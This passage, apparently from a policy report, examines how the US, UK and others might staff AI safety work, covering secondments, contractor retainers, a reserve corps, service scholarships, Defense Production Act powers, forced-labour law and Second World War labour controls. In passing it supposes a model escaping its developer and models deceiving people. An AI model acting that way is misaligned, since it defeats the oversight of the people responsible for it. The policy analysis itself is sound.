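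A researcher who takes a large pay cut to join such a body probably wants to publish, or to give advice that somebody will use. If she can't count on either, a higher salary may not persuade her. In March, before most of this turmoil, the center invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, 2026). A bill in Congress would extend the parent institute's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035 (Congress.wiki, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill would let the center hire this way for longer, but experts would still need a reason to join.

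Officials can also leave posts empty after creating them. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which promotes the department's ethical rules for AI, had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), which relays press accounts of a report by Congress's auditors, officials did not expect to fill the rest while they restructured the parent office. The officials blamed the reorganisation for the vacancies, though low pay may also have contributed.

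The US Tech Force suggests that the government can recruit ordinary engineers in large numbers when it makes an effort. The federal personnel office launched the programme in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Eleven months later it had about 500. But agencies use these engineers mainly to build and modernise government systems, and the programme does not show that senior alignment researchers would join for the same pay.

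| Body | Staff | Pay for technical staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | More than 100 technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 a year | Tests frontier models and studies their risks |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, US (now renamed) | Perhaps 20 to 35, judging by its budget | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary scale, more under special authorities | Tests frontier models and develops standards |
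| AI Office, EU | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff | From a little over €4,000 a month for contract agents | Enforces EU rules |
| Tech Force, US | About 500 | Roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year | Builds and modernises government systems |

### Secondments and short appointments

A government that can't persuade a specialist to leave her job may still be able to bring her in temporarily. LawAI identifies three ways to do this in the United States. All three avoid the usual competitive hiring process and allow intermittent work, so an agency can appoint someone in advance and call on her only when it needs her.

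| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Time limit | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Negotiable between agency and lender | Two years, with up to two more | Excludes companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | The agency, unless the expert waives her pay | None for intermittent work | Bars work that regular staff already do |
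| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category, but usually anyone | The agency | From 30 days to four years in the main categories | Has no way to share the cost |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act comes closest to ordinary secondment. A researcher at METR, for example, could join an agency for two years while METR, the agency, or both paid her salary. A charity could also give METR the money for her salary. She could lead a project but not supervise federal employees.

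The Act excludes for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which must by law weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The government therefore cannot use it to borrow the people who know the newest models best. The Act also excludes independent researchers and anyone who has worked for the lending organisation for less than 90 days.

LawAI suggests that Congress open the secondment scheme to companies that employ AI security specialists. The Pentagon already has a similar exchange with private firms. But a company could send employees who then influence the rules it has to follow. Congress could limit this risk by shortening the assignments, keeping seconded staff away from policy decisions, and making agencies report whom they have borrowed.

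Agencies can bring in people from companies through expert and consultant appointments. An expert who waives her government pay may keep receiving her normal salary from her employer. Otherwise, the agency can pay her at a rate of up to about $163,000 a year, the 2025 limit. But regulations forbid her to do the work of the agency's regular employees or to fill in when the agency is short of staff. An agency with ten evaluators can't use these appointments to add five more for the same job. Agencies have also been cautious about using them. The Federal Trade Commission, which is much larger than the AI center, had only nine unpaid experts in fiscal year 2021.

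Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to normal federal hiring rules. One allows an agency to fill a critical need for 30 days and renew the appointment once. Another lets university teachers work for up to 130 days a year, and a third covers fellowships and exchanges with industry for up to four years. The federal personnel office can create new categories without asking Congress, so this is probably the easiest route to adapt for AI safety. However, the agency has to pay the appointee on the government scale and has no formal way to share the cost with her employer.

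Hiring through these routes typically takes three to six months, and a personnel assignment can take a year. Lawyers on both sides have to agree on the terms, and agencies have to check that each consultant's job is lawful. The 30-day exception might work within days or a couple of weeks, but only if the candidate already had any security clearance she needed. These delays matter less for a two-year research post than in an emergency, although a good candidate may accept another offer while she waits.

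### Contractors on retainer

An agency can avoid many of the hiring rules by contracting with a specialist's employer. LawAI proposes "zero-hour" contracts, under which the agency completes the clearances and paperwork in advance and pays only for the hours people work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency makes similar arrangements for goods and services before disasters.

The agency could also sign a general contract with several companies and invite them to compete for each job. Setting up such a contract takes several months or more, but ordering work under an existing one takes a few weeks to two months. Competition may be weak in AI, because for some skills a handful of companies employ most of the people who have them.

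Retainers suit well-defined jobs, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or repairing a safeguard. They do not replace permanent staff, because contractors may not direct federal employees or make decisions that belong to the government. The agency also needs enough experts of its own to judge the contractors' work. If a developer's security team said it had contained a dangerous model, an agency with no evaluators could not check the claim.

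A zero-hour contract also guarantees little income. The consultancies that Schons and colleagues studied lacked spare staff or wanted larger contracts, so an agency might have to pay capable people a standing fee to keep time free.

### Clearances, shares and reluctant employers

LawAI's study describes four obstacles that affect most of these routes. Of these, security clearance takes the longest. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months, often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Past drug use can disqualify an applicant at one agency and make little difference at another. Some agencies let people start on an interim clearance but restrict them so tightly that they can do little useful work.

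Foreign citizens cannot hold an American security clearance, although agencies can sometimes arrange limited access. The rule excludes a large part of the field. Foreign citizens received 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to White House figures that LawAI cites. But much safety research involves no classified information, so an agency could keep some of its posts unclassified. One category of Schedule A allows agencies to hire foreign citizens when the agencies can't find a qualified American.

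Shares make it harder for government to recruit people from AI developers. Federal employees may not take part in matters that would directly affect their own finances or their outside employer's, and the ban covers unvested shares. A researcher with $2 million in unvested shares would be unwise to give them up for six weeks in government.

Agencies can ease some of the conflict-of-interest rules for a recruit from industry by making her a special government employee, a status for people they expect to work no more than 130 days a year. She can then keep drawing her company salary while she serves. But the criminal ban on acting in matters that affect her own or her employer's finances still applies unless the agency grants a waiver. Some restrictions continue after she leaves. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read them so cautiously that a returning academic could not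 work on any matter in which she had been substantially involved for the government.

Employers also have reasons to refuse to release staff. A developer whose model has just caused an accident needs its best engineers to repair the damage, and so do its rivals if their models share the fault. Either side can end a personnel assignment at any time, so a university or non-profit that has promised to lend someone can still keep her in an emergency. An academic expert told LawAI that universities could be reluctant to release people for government service even in normal times.

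### A national AI reserve corps

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve of specialists who keep their normal jobs until the government calls them up. Members would include independent researchers and staff from companies, universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. A permanent office would select them by skill, obtain their clearances in advance and handle requests from agencies. LawAI thinks this is the only one of its proposals that might meet the government's emergency needs on its own.

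Reservists would be special government employees, so they could serve for up to about 130 days a year and keep their company salaries. The government could pay them on its normal scale, or Congress could authorise higher rates or a capped stipend. The study would strongly encourage employers to make up any gap between government pay and reservists' usual pay, including with company shares.

Reservists would also get job protection like that of military reservists, whom American employers generally have to take back after service. This would reassure a researcher who feared losing her job, but would be less welcome to a small non-profit, which might have to do without its only expert on a subject for months and then take her back.

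Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge. The study therefore recommends regular exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and agencies rehearse a crisis together. The office could hold them alongside large AI conferences, where many reservists would already be.

It is less clear who should run the corps.

| Possible host | Advantages | Drawbacks |
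|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige, and experience with earlier technology teams | Little capacity to run operations, and exposure to each president's priorities |
| Department of Energy | Many scientists, and long practice in working with outside laboratories | Emergencies are not its main job |
| Department of Homeland Security | Legal powers and experience in emergencies | Other priorities, and a poor reputation with some researchers |
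| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Houses the AI center, which understands the models | Small, busy and inexperienced in emergencies |

Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a programme under Homeland Security, because they thought the department was bureaucratic or objected to its work. In a voluntary scheme, such objections could matter more than legal powers. The AI center might have seemed the obvious place for the corps in 2025, but it has since lost two directors and may lose more senior officials to the White House.

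The reserve would be weakest if a model escaped from its developer. That company's engineers would know most about the model, but their shares would give them a financial interest in the government's response. The agency would have to grant them waivers or keep them away from some decisions and information. They could still help as company employees, as they presumably would without a reserve. The reserve's main benefit in this case would be to give the government access to people from elsewhere who could check the company's account.

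A reserve would also do little for long research projects. If 200 members each spent ten days a year on exercises and 20 on emergencies, they would work 6,000 days a year, equivalent to about 27 full-time staff, with a third of that time going to exercises. But people serving 30 days a year could not spend two years studying deception in models. For lasting safety work, a government would do better to fund permanent posts and keep the reserve for sudden peaks in demand.

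The national reserve that the White House ordered in June 2026 may or may not offer the job protection and pay that LawAI thought necessary to attract members.

### Scholarships in return for service

The last voluntary route is to train new people who agree to work in the field afterwards. The closest American example is CyberCorps, which the National Science Foundation has run since the early 2000s with the federal personnel office and, later, the Department of Homeland Security. It covers cybersecurity, so its graduates have some of the skills that AI developers need to protect their models. In 2024, the foundation reported on a possible AI version.

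A CyberCorps scholarship pays a student's tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In recent years the stipend has been $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for postgraduates. In return, the student must work in a government cybersecurity job for as long as the scholarship lasted. Most graduates join federal agencies, although some may work for state, local or tribal governments. If a graduate does not find a qualifying job within 18 months or leaves before completing her service, the scholarship can become a loan she must repay.

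The scholarship obliges the student to take a qualifying job, but no agency promises to hire her. For years this hardly mattered, because agencies wanted cybersecurity staff, and officials reported that more than nine in ten graduates found qualifying jobs. That is a good record, but it does not show how many would have joined the government without a scholarship, since students who already want public service are the most likely to apply.

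Evidence on how long they stay is weaker. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the foundation had not fully met its legal duty to evaluate how well the programme recruited people and kept them in public service, and to publish the results. Graduates who leave as soon as their obligation ends still count as successful placements. If most graduates did that, the programme would provide a steady supply of junior staff but few senior specialists.

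On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring, and he later extended the freeze until mid-October. Agencies withdrew job offers from CyberCorps graduates, and some new recruits lost their jobs when agencies dismissed probationary staff. The freeze's national security exceptions did not protect every cybersecurity post. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an obvious employer for these graduates, lost about a third of its workforce that year.

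Graduates who could not find government jobs faced repaying their scholarships. After a two-year master's degree, a graduate would owe $74,000 for the stipend, plus tuition. The programme can give them more time to look, but that helps only if agencies start hiring again. Those who took private jobs to pay the rent risked turning their scholarships into debt, even if they had wanted to work for the government.

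A simple formula shows what went wrong. If *N* students graduate, *J* funded posts are open to them and each student owes *T* years, the government gets at most

*T* × min(*N*, *J*)

years of service. With 100 graduates, 60 posts and two years each, that is 120 years of work instead of 200, and the other 40 graduates face a debt because the government did not hire them. Doubling the number of scholarships would add no service at all and would leave 140 people in that position.

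The same would happen with AI safety scholarships if nobody had funded jobs for the graduates. On $10 million a year, the American AI center could not employ even one modest class of them. Scholarships also produce junior researchers, while there are stronger signs of a shortage of compute and of people who can direct research.

A better scheme would bind the government as well as the student. The government could set aside money for each graduate's salary when it awards the scholarship, and cancel the debt if it later withdraws the post. It could also accept service at universities, non-profits and state agencies, so that graduates could still find qualifying work during a federal hiring freeze. Guaranteed salaries would make the scheme look much more expensive, but an honest budget would include them as well as the scholarships. A scholarship costing $120,000 might commit the government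 to another $700,000 for two years' employment at the Institute for Progress's rate of about $350,000 a year.

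## What a government may compel, and what wartime labour controls achieved

A graduate offered a guaranteed salary can still choose to work somewhere else. If safety posts stayed empty, a government could order a company to do safety work, order a person to do it, forbid a person to leave a job, or forbid a person to leave the country.

| Order | Example | Position in the United States | What it would not secure |
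|---|---|---|---|
| A company must do work | A developer must test a model for dangerous abilities | Sometimes lawful under the Defense Production Act, though lawyers dispute how far | Staff willing to do the work |
| A person must do work | An engineer must join a federal testing team | Unconstitutional, apart from military service and a few civic duties | Effort and ideas |
| A person may not leave a job | A safety researcher may not resign | Very hard to square with the Constitution | Her assignment to safety, since her manager could still move her |
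| A person may not leave the country | A researcher may not take a post in London | Possible for some citizens on national security grounds | Any safety work at all |

### Orders to companies

The main American power over companies is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Its priorities clause, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president put contracts that promote national defence ahead of a company's other work and require capable companies to accept them. But it covers only contracts "other than contracts of employment", so the president can't use it to move an engineer to a new employer or keep her with her current one.

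He can give the order to her employer instead. The company then assigns her to the work, and she can do it or resign. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order under the Act faces up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine, but an engineer who resigns has not broken an order addressed to her company.

Suppose officials order a developer to test a new model, and the job takes 1,000 person-days of work. A team of 25 evaluators would finish in 40 days. If five of them resigned in protest, the other 20 would need 50 days, or longer if one of the five was the only person who understood the test software.

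*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) recounts a similar case from 2020, when President Trump used the Act to direct meat-processing plants to stay open during the pandemic. The order did not require anyone to work, and many workers stayed at home for fear of infection. Officials in Iowa warned that people who refused to return could lose their unemployment benefits. An AI researcher with savings and other job offers would have much less to fear from such a threat.

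It is unclear how much new work the government may demand from a company. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government often uses the Act to get ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, and the law on this is well settled. It has much less experience using the Act to force a company to accept new kinds of work, or to allocate a company's goods and services among customers.

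Federal emergency officials have interpreted the law as requiring a company to accept an order even for a product it does not normally make. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a study for Georgetown University, finds the law's wording ambiguous and thinks Congress should make this requirement explicit if it wants it. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company refuse an order for a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise. Judges have also become reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague laws.

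A developer that already tests models for paying customers would struggle to refuse a government order for more tests, but if told to start a five-year programme on the inner workings of models, it could reply that it sells no such service. During the pandemic, officials resolved such problems case by case. For example, Ford and General Motors, which do not ordinarily make ventilators, worked with companies that do.

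The Act could also work against safety. The Pentagon threatened to use it to obtain Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on military use. Rozenshtein, writing about that threat, thinks the government would have a reasonable argument if it wanted only to change the terms of sale, and a weaker one if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards. Retraining looks more like making a new product and might also raise free-speech questions. But the threat alone could be enough to change a company's mind, even if the government would lose in court. If Congress strengthened the Act to support safety research, a president with other aims could use the stronger powers too.

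The Act also authorises the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". That clause does not repeat the exclusion for employment contracts, so an official might argue that a researcher's labour is a service the president can allocate. This reading would be strained, because the Act excludes employment contracts a few lines earlier, and it would conflict with the constitutional ban on forced labour. Baker found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

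Safety work would also have to count as national defence. The Act's definition includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and communication networks. Mehra reads the Act narrowly. She argues that it is for real shortages of things the country needs for its defence, and that President Biden went too far when he invoked it against speculative future harm from AI. On her reading, an order to study whether future models might deceive people would probably fail, while an order to help repair a grid that a model had just attacked would have a much better chance.

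### Compelling chips and information instead

The Act may be more useful for getting computing power to safety researchers than for getting the researchers themselves. Baker suggests that the government could claim priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. Such an order would not conscript anyone, and computing resources, unlike researchers, can't resign. If compute is the scarcer input, as the evidence from inside the companies suggests, power over data centres would help a safety team more than power over engineers.

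Another part of the Act lets the government survey an industry and demand records, by subpoena if necessary. Baker notes that the surveys can cover employment and research. Developers do not publish figures on safety staff, vacancies and waits for chips, but officials could use this power to collect them. When Baker looked, the Commerce Department's last published assessment of American AI dated from 1994.

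In 2023 the Biden administration used this information power to make developers report on training and safety tests, under an order since rescinded. Mehra objects that such reporting had little to do with defence production. A workforce survey would be easier to justify, because the Act expressly allows studies of what an industry can produce.

The Act also contains two powers to recruit people who agree to serve. Agencies can hire outside the competitive civil service, though Baker put the highest salary at about $207,000 in 2019. They can also take on unpaid experts and maintain a reserve of executives for emergencies. That reserve was active in the 1950s but then declined, and Baker saw little effect when the Obama administration revived it. A new AI reserve could easily become inactive or ineffective too.

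The Act was in force in late 2026. Most of its powers were due to end on 30 September, but a stopgap funding bill extended them to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that the president signed the bill in early September. The administration was still using the Act in late October, when it announced $150 million for petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). Congress had previously let the Act lapse in September 1990, and President George H. W. Bush had to imitate parts of it by executive order during the Gulf War.

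According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but restrict priority orders to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, though nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. A president who wanted to order safety tests would first have to declare an emergency. Presidents have often declared national emergencies, so this requirement would mainly restrain a president who was reluctant to declare one.

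### Orders to people

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, also forbids "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has read this to protect ordinary employees. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), it struck down a law that in practice let the state convict a man of fraud because he had taken an advance on his wages and then left the job. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), on a similar Florida law, Justice Robert Jackson explained that workers' defence against bad pay and conditions is the power to change employers, because an employer has little reason to treat workers well if they can't leave.

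The US Supreme Court has allowed some exceptions to the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916) it let Florida require able-bodied men to work on the roads six days a year, a duty that American towns had imposed for centuries. Two years later, in the *Selective Draft Law Cases*, it upheld military conscription. It held that the power to raise armies included the power to compel men to serve, and that fighting for one's country was a citizen's duty, not servitude.

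Congress has also conscripted people for their professional skills. In 1950 it authorised a special draft of doctors and dentists. The draft first called men who had trained at public expense or been excused from service to study during the Second World War, and had then served little or not at all. A similar draft of AI engineers is possible, but Congress would have to pass a new law, because no president has had the authority to draft anyone since 1973. The draft would also put the engineers in the armed forces, where commanders might consider other work more urgent than alignment research.

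Whether Congress could order civilians into civilian jobs during a war is unsettled, because it has never passed a general law for the Supreme Court to review. Supporters of such a law in the 1940s argued that if the government could send men to fight and die, it could also send them to work in a shipyard. Opponents objected that the shipyard's owner would profit from their work. The same objection would apply to an order that sent an engineer to work for OpenAI or Anthropic.

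Companies cannot get round these limits through ordinary contract law. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court forbade the singer Johanna Wagner to perform for a rival theatre, but it would not order her to sing for the one she had signed with. American courts follow the same general rule. Under a 1992 Act, courts in Britain may not compel an employee to work by enforcing the contract. An employer can sometimes sue for the money it lost when a researcher left early, but the loss is hard to prove and a successful claim does not bring the researcher back.

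### The forced-labour ban in other countries

International law has a similar prohibition but spells out its exceptions. The International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work that a person has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty. It excludes compulsory military service, but only for work of a purely military character, so a country could not easily use this exception to conscript an engineer and send her to a private AI laboratory. Britain and China have ratified the convention, but the United States has not.

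The convention also excludes work in an emergency, such as a war, flood, famine or epidemic, or anything else that endangers the life or well-being of the population. An AI model that was disrupting hospitals might qualify, and officials could then compel help from people who knew how to stop it. A general fear that AI will become dangerous in five years fits the exception poorly. The organisation's supervisory experts have insisted that governments use the exception only for sudden events and only for as long as the danger requires.

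Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU's members, has much the same structure. It forbids forced labour but exempts military service, normal civic obligations and service in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. In a war or comparable public emergency, a state may suspend the ban on forced labour, but never the ban on slavery.

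In the early 1960s, Norway was short of dentists in the north, and a law allowed the government to send new dental graduates there for up to two years. One of them, Stein Iversen, left his post early, was fined and complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened cases for the court. The Commission rejected his complaint by six votes to four. Four members of the majority thought the work was not forced labour because it was short, well paid and in his own profession. The other two relied on the emergency exception.

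*Iversen* is the most encouraging precedent for a government that wants to send AI graduates into safety posts for a year or two. But the vote was close, and the case is more than 60 years old. Norway could also point to patients who had no dentist, whereas a ministry would find it harder to identify people harmed by a company's shortage of interpretability researchers.

In a later case, *Chitos v. Greece* (2015), the Greek army had demanded more than €100,000 from an anaesthetist who resigned before completing the service he owed for his training. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may expect some years of work in exchange for training and may recover some of its costs. It still found a violation because the repayment terms put too heavy a burden on him. A return-of-service scheme in Europe would need to set a debt that a graduate could realistically pay.

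British ministers have less emergency power than their wartime predecessors. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations quickly, but these lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again, and they cannot impose military service or ban strikes. Parliament could pass a stronger law, but would have to show that the law complied with Article 4 or suspend that article's protection.

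### Stopping people from leaving the country

China has gone furthest in limiting the travel of AI specialists. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might give away secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. People who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, describe whom they had met. The policy was closer to strong official advice than to a general ban.

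The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. A year later the Financial Times reported that Beijing had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving China while officials reviewed the sale. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a list of who is restricted.

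The reported aim was to protect technology and keep it in China. Nothing in the reports suggests that officials wanted to strengthen safety work, and an exit ban could not do that by itself, because a researcher who has to stay in China can still move from a safety team to a product team. The ban could weaken safety if it stops researchers from comparing methods with foreign colleagues.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country. Governments may restrict that freedom by law when they need to protect national security or public order. American officials have some power to do so through passports. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents abroad.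 Banning alignment researchers from taking jobs in London would go far beyond what the Court allowed in that case.

Much of the American AI workforce comes from abroad, and many hold foreign passports that Washington can't revoke. If the government tried to keep them by other means, foreign students might stop coming. An exit ban that retained 50 specialists but deterred 100 newcomers would leave the country with 50 fewer people than if it had no ban, though it might take years for anyone to notice.

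### Britain in the Second World War

Britain's large-scale reservation of skilled workers is the best-documented case. In the First World War, so many skilled men volunteered for the army that munitions factories ran short of them. To prevent this from happening again, the government published a Schedule of Reserved Occupations in January 1939, eight months before the Second World War began. The schedule covered about five million men.

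Each occupation had an age of reservation, and the forces would not ordinarily call up a man who had reached it. If the age for a trade was 25, the trade kept its experienced workers but lost its 22-year-olds. This was easy to administer, since a clerk needed to know only a man's job and date of birth. But it protected good and bad toolmakers equally, whether they made tank parts or lawnmowers. It also did not stop them from leaving a tank factory for a firm that paid more. Some men evaded reservation by concealing their trade so that they could enlist.

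H. M. D. Parker's official history, *Manpower* (1957), describes how the government refined its controls. In 1941 the Ministry of Labour began to set lower reservation ages for men doing important work at approved firms. From the start of 1942 it raised the ages month by month and replaced the general exemption with individual deferments, for which employers had to apply. Officials started with a crude list and drew finer distinctions as the shortage worsened, much as Ukraine has done more recently with its lists of critical companies.

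The ministry kept a Central Register of scientists, engineers and other professionals, which it built up from early 1939 with the help of the Royal Society and the professional institutions. It recorded the qualifications of tens of thousands of people who had volunteered their details. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow helped to match the scientists to jobs. In the first months of the war, many people on the register complained that nobody had contacted them. Officials knew who was on the register, but departments had not yet created enough posts or worked out whom they needed.

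By 1941 there was a real shortage, especially of physicists and radio engineers for radar. A register and the power to direct people into jobs had helped to share out the physicists but could not increase their number, so the government paid for shortened university courses in the subjects it needed.

The British government gained the legal power to direct people in May 1940, when Parliament passed an emergency Act in a single day as the German army advanced through France. Regulation 58A then allowed the Minister of Labour to direct anyone in the country to perform any service they could perform. Ernest Bevin, the minister, had until then led Britain's largest trade union. He preferred persuasion, and by mid-1941 he had issued only a few thousand individual directions. He used the power much more later in the war, when volunteers were running out.

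Under the Essential Work Order of March 1941, once the ministry declared a firm's work essential, an employee needed a government official's permission to leave, and the employer needed permission to dismiss anyone except for serious misconduct. Either side could appeal to a local board. In return, workers received a guaranteed weekly wage, and the ministry listed a firm only once it was satisfied with the firm's pay and welfare. The order covered almost six million workers by the end of 1941 and about eight and a half million later in the war.

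Anyone who defied a direction or left without permission risked up to three months in prison and a £100 fine from a magistrate, and a higher court could impose more. But a determined group could make the penalties unworkable. In January 1942 miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent went on strike, which another wartime order had made illegal. Prosecutors charged about a thousand of them, and the court imprisoned three union officials and fined the rest. The strike continued, and the government released the three men after 11 days. By May only nine miners had paid their fines.

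People could also stay in a job and do less of it. In coal mining, which came under the Essential Work Order in 1941, official figures show absence rising from about 7 per cent of shifts in 1939 to 16 per cent in 1945. The controls can't explain the whole rise, because miners were older and more tired by the end of the war. But the figures show that stopping people from resigning did not secure their full effort. Mine managers could count who was missing, but it is harder to measure how much effort a researcher is withholding.

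From December 1943, Britain also drew lots among young men due for military service and sent some of them to work in coal mines instead. Including volunteers, there were about 48,000 of these "Bevin boys". They had a few weeks' training, and most hauled coal or did maintenance. Governments can direct people into jobs like these in large numbers because almost any healthy young man can learn them quickly, but choosing alignment experiments can't be taught in a few weeks.

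### The United States in the Second World War

The United States tried to use less compulsion. Its National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, which began in 1940, sent detailed questionnaires to members of professional societies and recorded the answers on punched cards. It eventually held several hundred thousand names. An official who needed a chemist with good German could sort the cards and find one in hours. But for the most important projects, leading scientists tended to recruit people they already knew. Like LinkedIn searches for AI researchers, the Roster was better at finding a rare combination of skills than at judging ability.

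The War Manpower Commission, which President Roosevelt created in April 1942, had to stop workers from moving between war factories for higher pay. That September, it first required miners and loggers in the western states to get a certificate before changing jobs. In April 1943 it extended controls to about 27 million workers in essential activities. Anyone who left such a job without a statement of availability from the old employer or the government's employment service generally had to wait 60 days before starting another.

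These rules put most of the pressure on the new employer. A welder could still quit, but no other war factory was supposed to hire him until the 60 days were up. The commission thus avoided the constitutional problem of punishing people for resigning. The regulations carried a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, but in practice the commission relied on employers' cooperation and the waiting period.

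Many workers quit despite the wartime controls. Factory workers quit at a rate of about 5 per cent a month in 1943 and 1944, so a plant with 1,000 jobs would have had about 600 resignations a year. Some people left with permission, and others gave up paid work altogether. Even more might have left without the controls, but the figures are a reason to doubt that a hiring restriction would keep a safety team together.

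Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944 and again in January 1945. The 1945 bill would have made men between 18 and 45 liable to penalties if they left essential jobs or refused to take them. The House passed it in February. The War Department fought hard for the bill, according to Fairchild and Grossman's official army history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959). The main union federations and the leading business associations opposed it. The Senate rejected a compromise version by 46 votes to 29 on 3 April, five weeks before Germany surrendered.

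The armed forces supplied some research staff by compulsion. The army's Special Engineer Detachment assigned soldiers with technical training, many of them draftees, to the atomic bomb project. By the summer of 1945 about 1,800 were working at Los Alamos as machinists, technicians and junior scientists. This is probably the closest precedent for conscripting people into a frontier laboratory, and it apparently worked well. But these men would often have been sent to the infantry otherwise, and they assisted civilian scientists who had chosen to be there. The project did not hold those scientists by force. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat concluded in late 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb, he asked to leave and the authorities let him go.

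A comparison of wartime Britain and the United States can't separate the effect of labour controls from the effect of being closer to defeat. By June 1944 about 55 per cent of Britain's workforce was in the armed forces or war industry, compared with about 40 per cent in the United States. Britain had stronger controls, but it had also been fighting for longer, had suffered heavy bombing and had feared invasion, while the United States began with millions of unemployed workers to draw on.

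### What is missing today

Both countries introduced these controls during a declared war, when most people accepted that losing would be a catastrophe. After the danger passed, people were much less willing to give or obey orders. The Attlee government revived a limited power to direct British workers during an economic crisis in 1947, but hardly used it and gave it up in 1950. Some AI researchers believe the present danger is comparable to a war, but other researchers and most governments do not act as if they agree.

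Bevin also offered workers something in return. Unions helped run the system, employers lost the power to dismiss people, and a worker who could not leave had a guaranteed wage. For many men, a reserved job was safer than the army. Today, a researcher reserved for safety work would often have to give up a better-paid job in product development, which she might consider harmless. If she thought officials were using her to help one company or one president, she might not consent even for a good salary.

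AI skills also change faster than wartime trades did. A toolmaker listed in the Schedule in 1939 was still useful in 1944, but a list of scarce AI skills could go out of date within a year as AI agents take over more of the work. Gan's scenario of automated AI research would be over in 18 months, and wartime governments took about that long to impose their main controls. Britain brought in the Essential Work Order 18 months after declaring war, and the main American controls came 16 months after Pearl Harbor.

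The task would be easier now in one respect. Wartime officials had to track millions of people across tens of thousands of firms, whereas the few leading AI developers together employ hundreds or low thousands of safety staff. A government could contact all of them in a week. Most would probably help without an order in an emergency lasting days or weeks. If the work were a research programme lasting years, an order would not give them a reason to do it well.

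## Settling conflicts with defence and commercial employers

An engineer who could spend several years on safety research could also spend them on a military targeting system or a commercial product. The employers who want her for those jobs have serious reasons, so anyone designing a policy to reserve engineers for safety work has to decide when that work takes priority.

### The defence claim

Armed forces want AI engineers to help them sift intelligence, plan operations, defend their networks and attack other networks. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, also wants to use AI to manage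 battles and develop weapons. Most of these uses require engineers to connect a model to classified networks, test it on military data and find out how it behaves when an enemy feeds it false information.

War Force and Tech Force recruit AI specialists as civilians. In late 2025 the US Army also created a career field for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. Countries with conscription can select people at a younger age. Since 1979, Israel's Talpiot programme has picked a few dozen gifted school-leavers a year, paid for their degrees in subjects such as physics and computer science, and kept them in military research for years afterwards.

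The most publicised American scheme is Detachment 201, which the Army set up in June 2025 to bring technology executives into its reserve. The first four members joined as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. According to press reports, each committed to about 120 hours a year, or 480 hours in total. That is roughly a quarter of one full-time job, so the Army gained advice and contacts but very little labour. Palantir, OpenAI and Meta were all doing military work at the time. The Army said it would keep the four away from projects that might profit them or their companies, which presumably ruled out some of the subjects they knew best.

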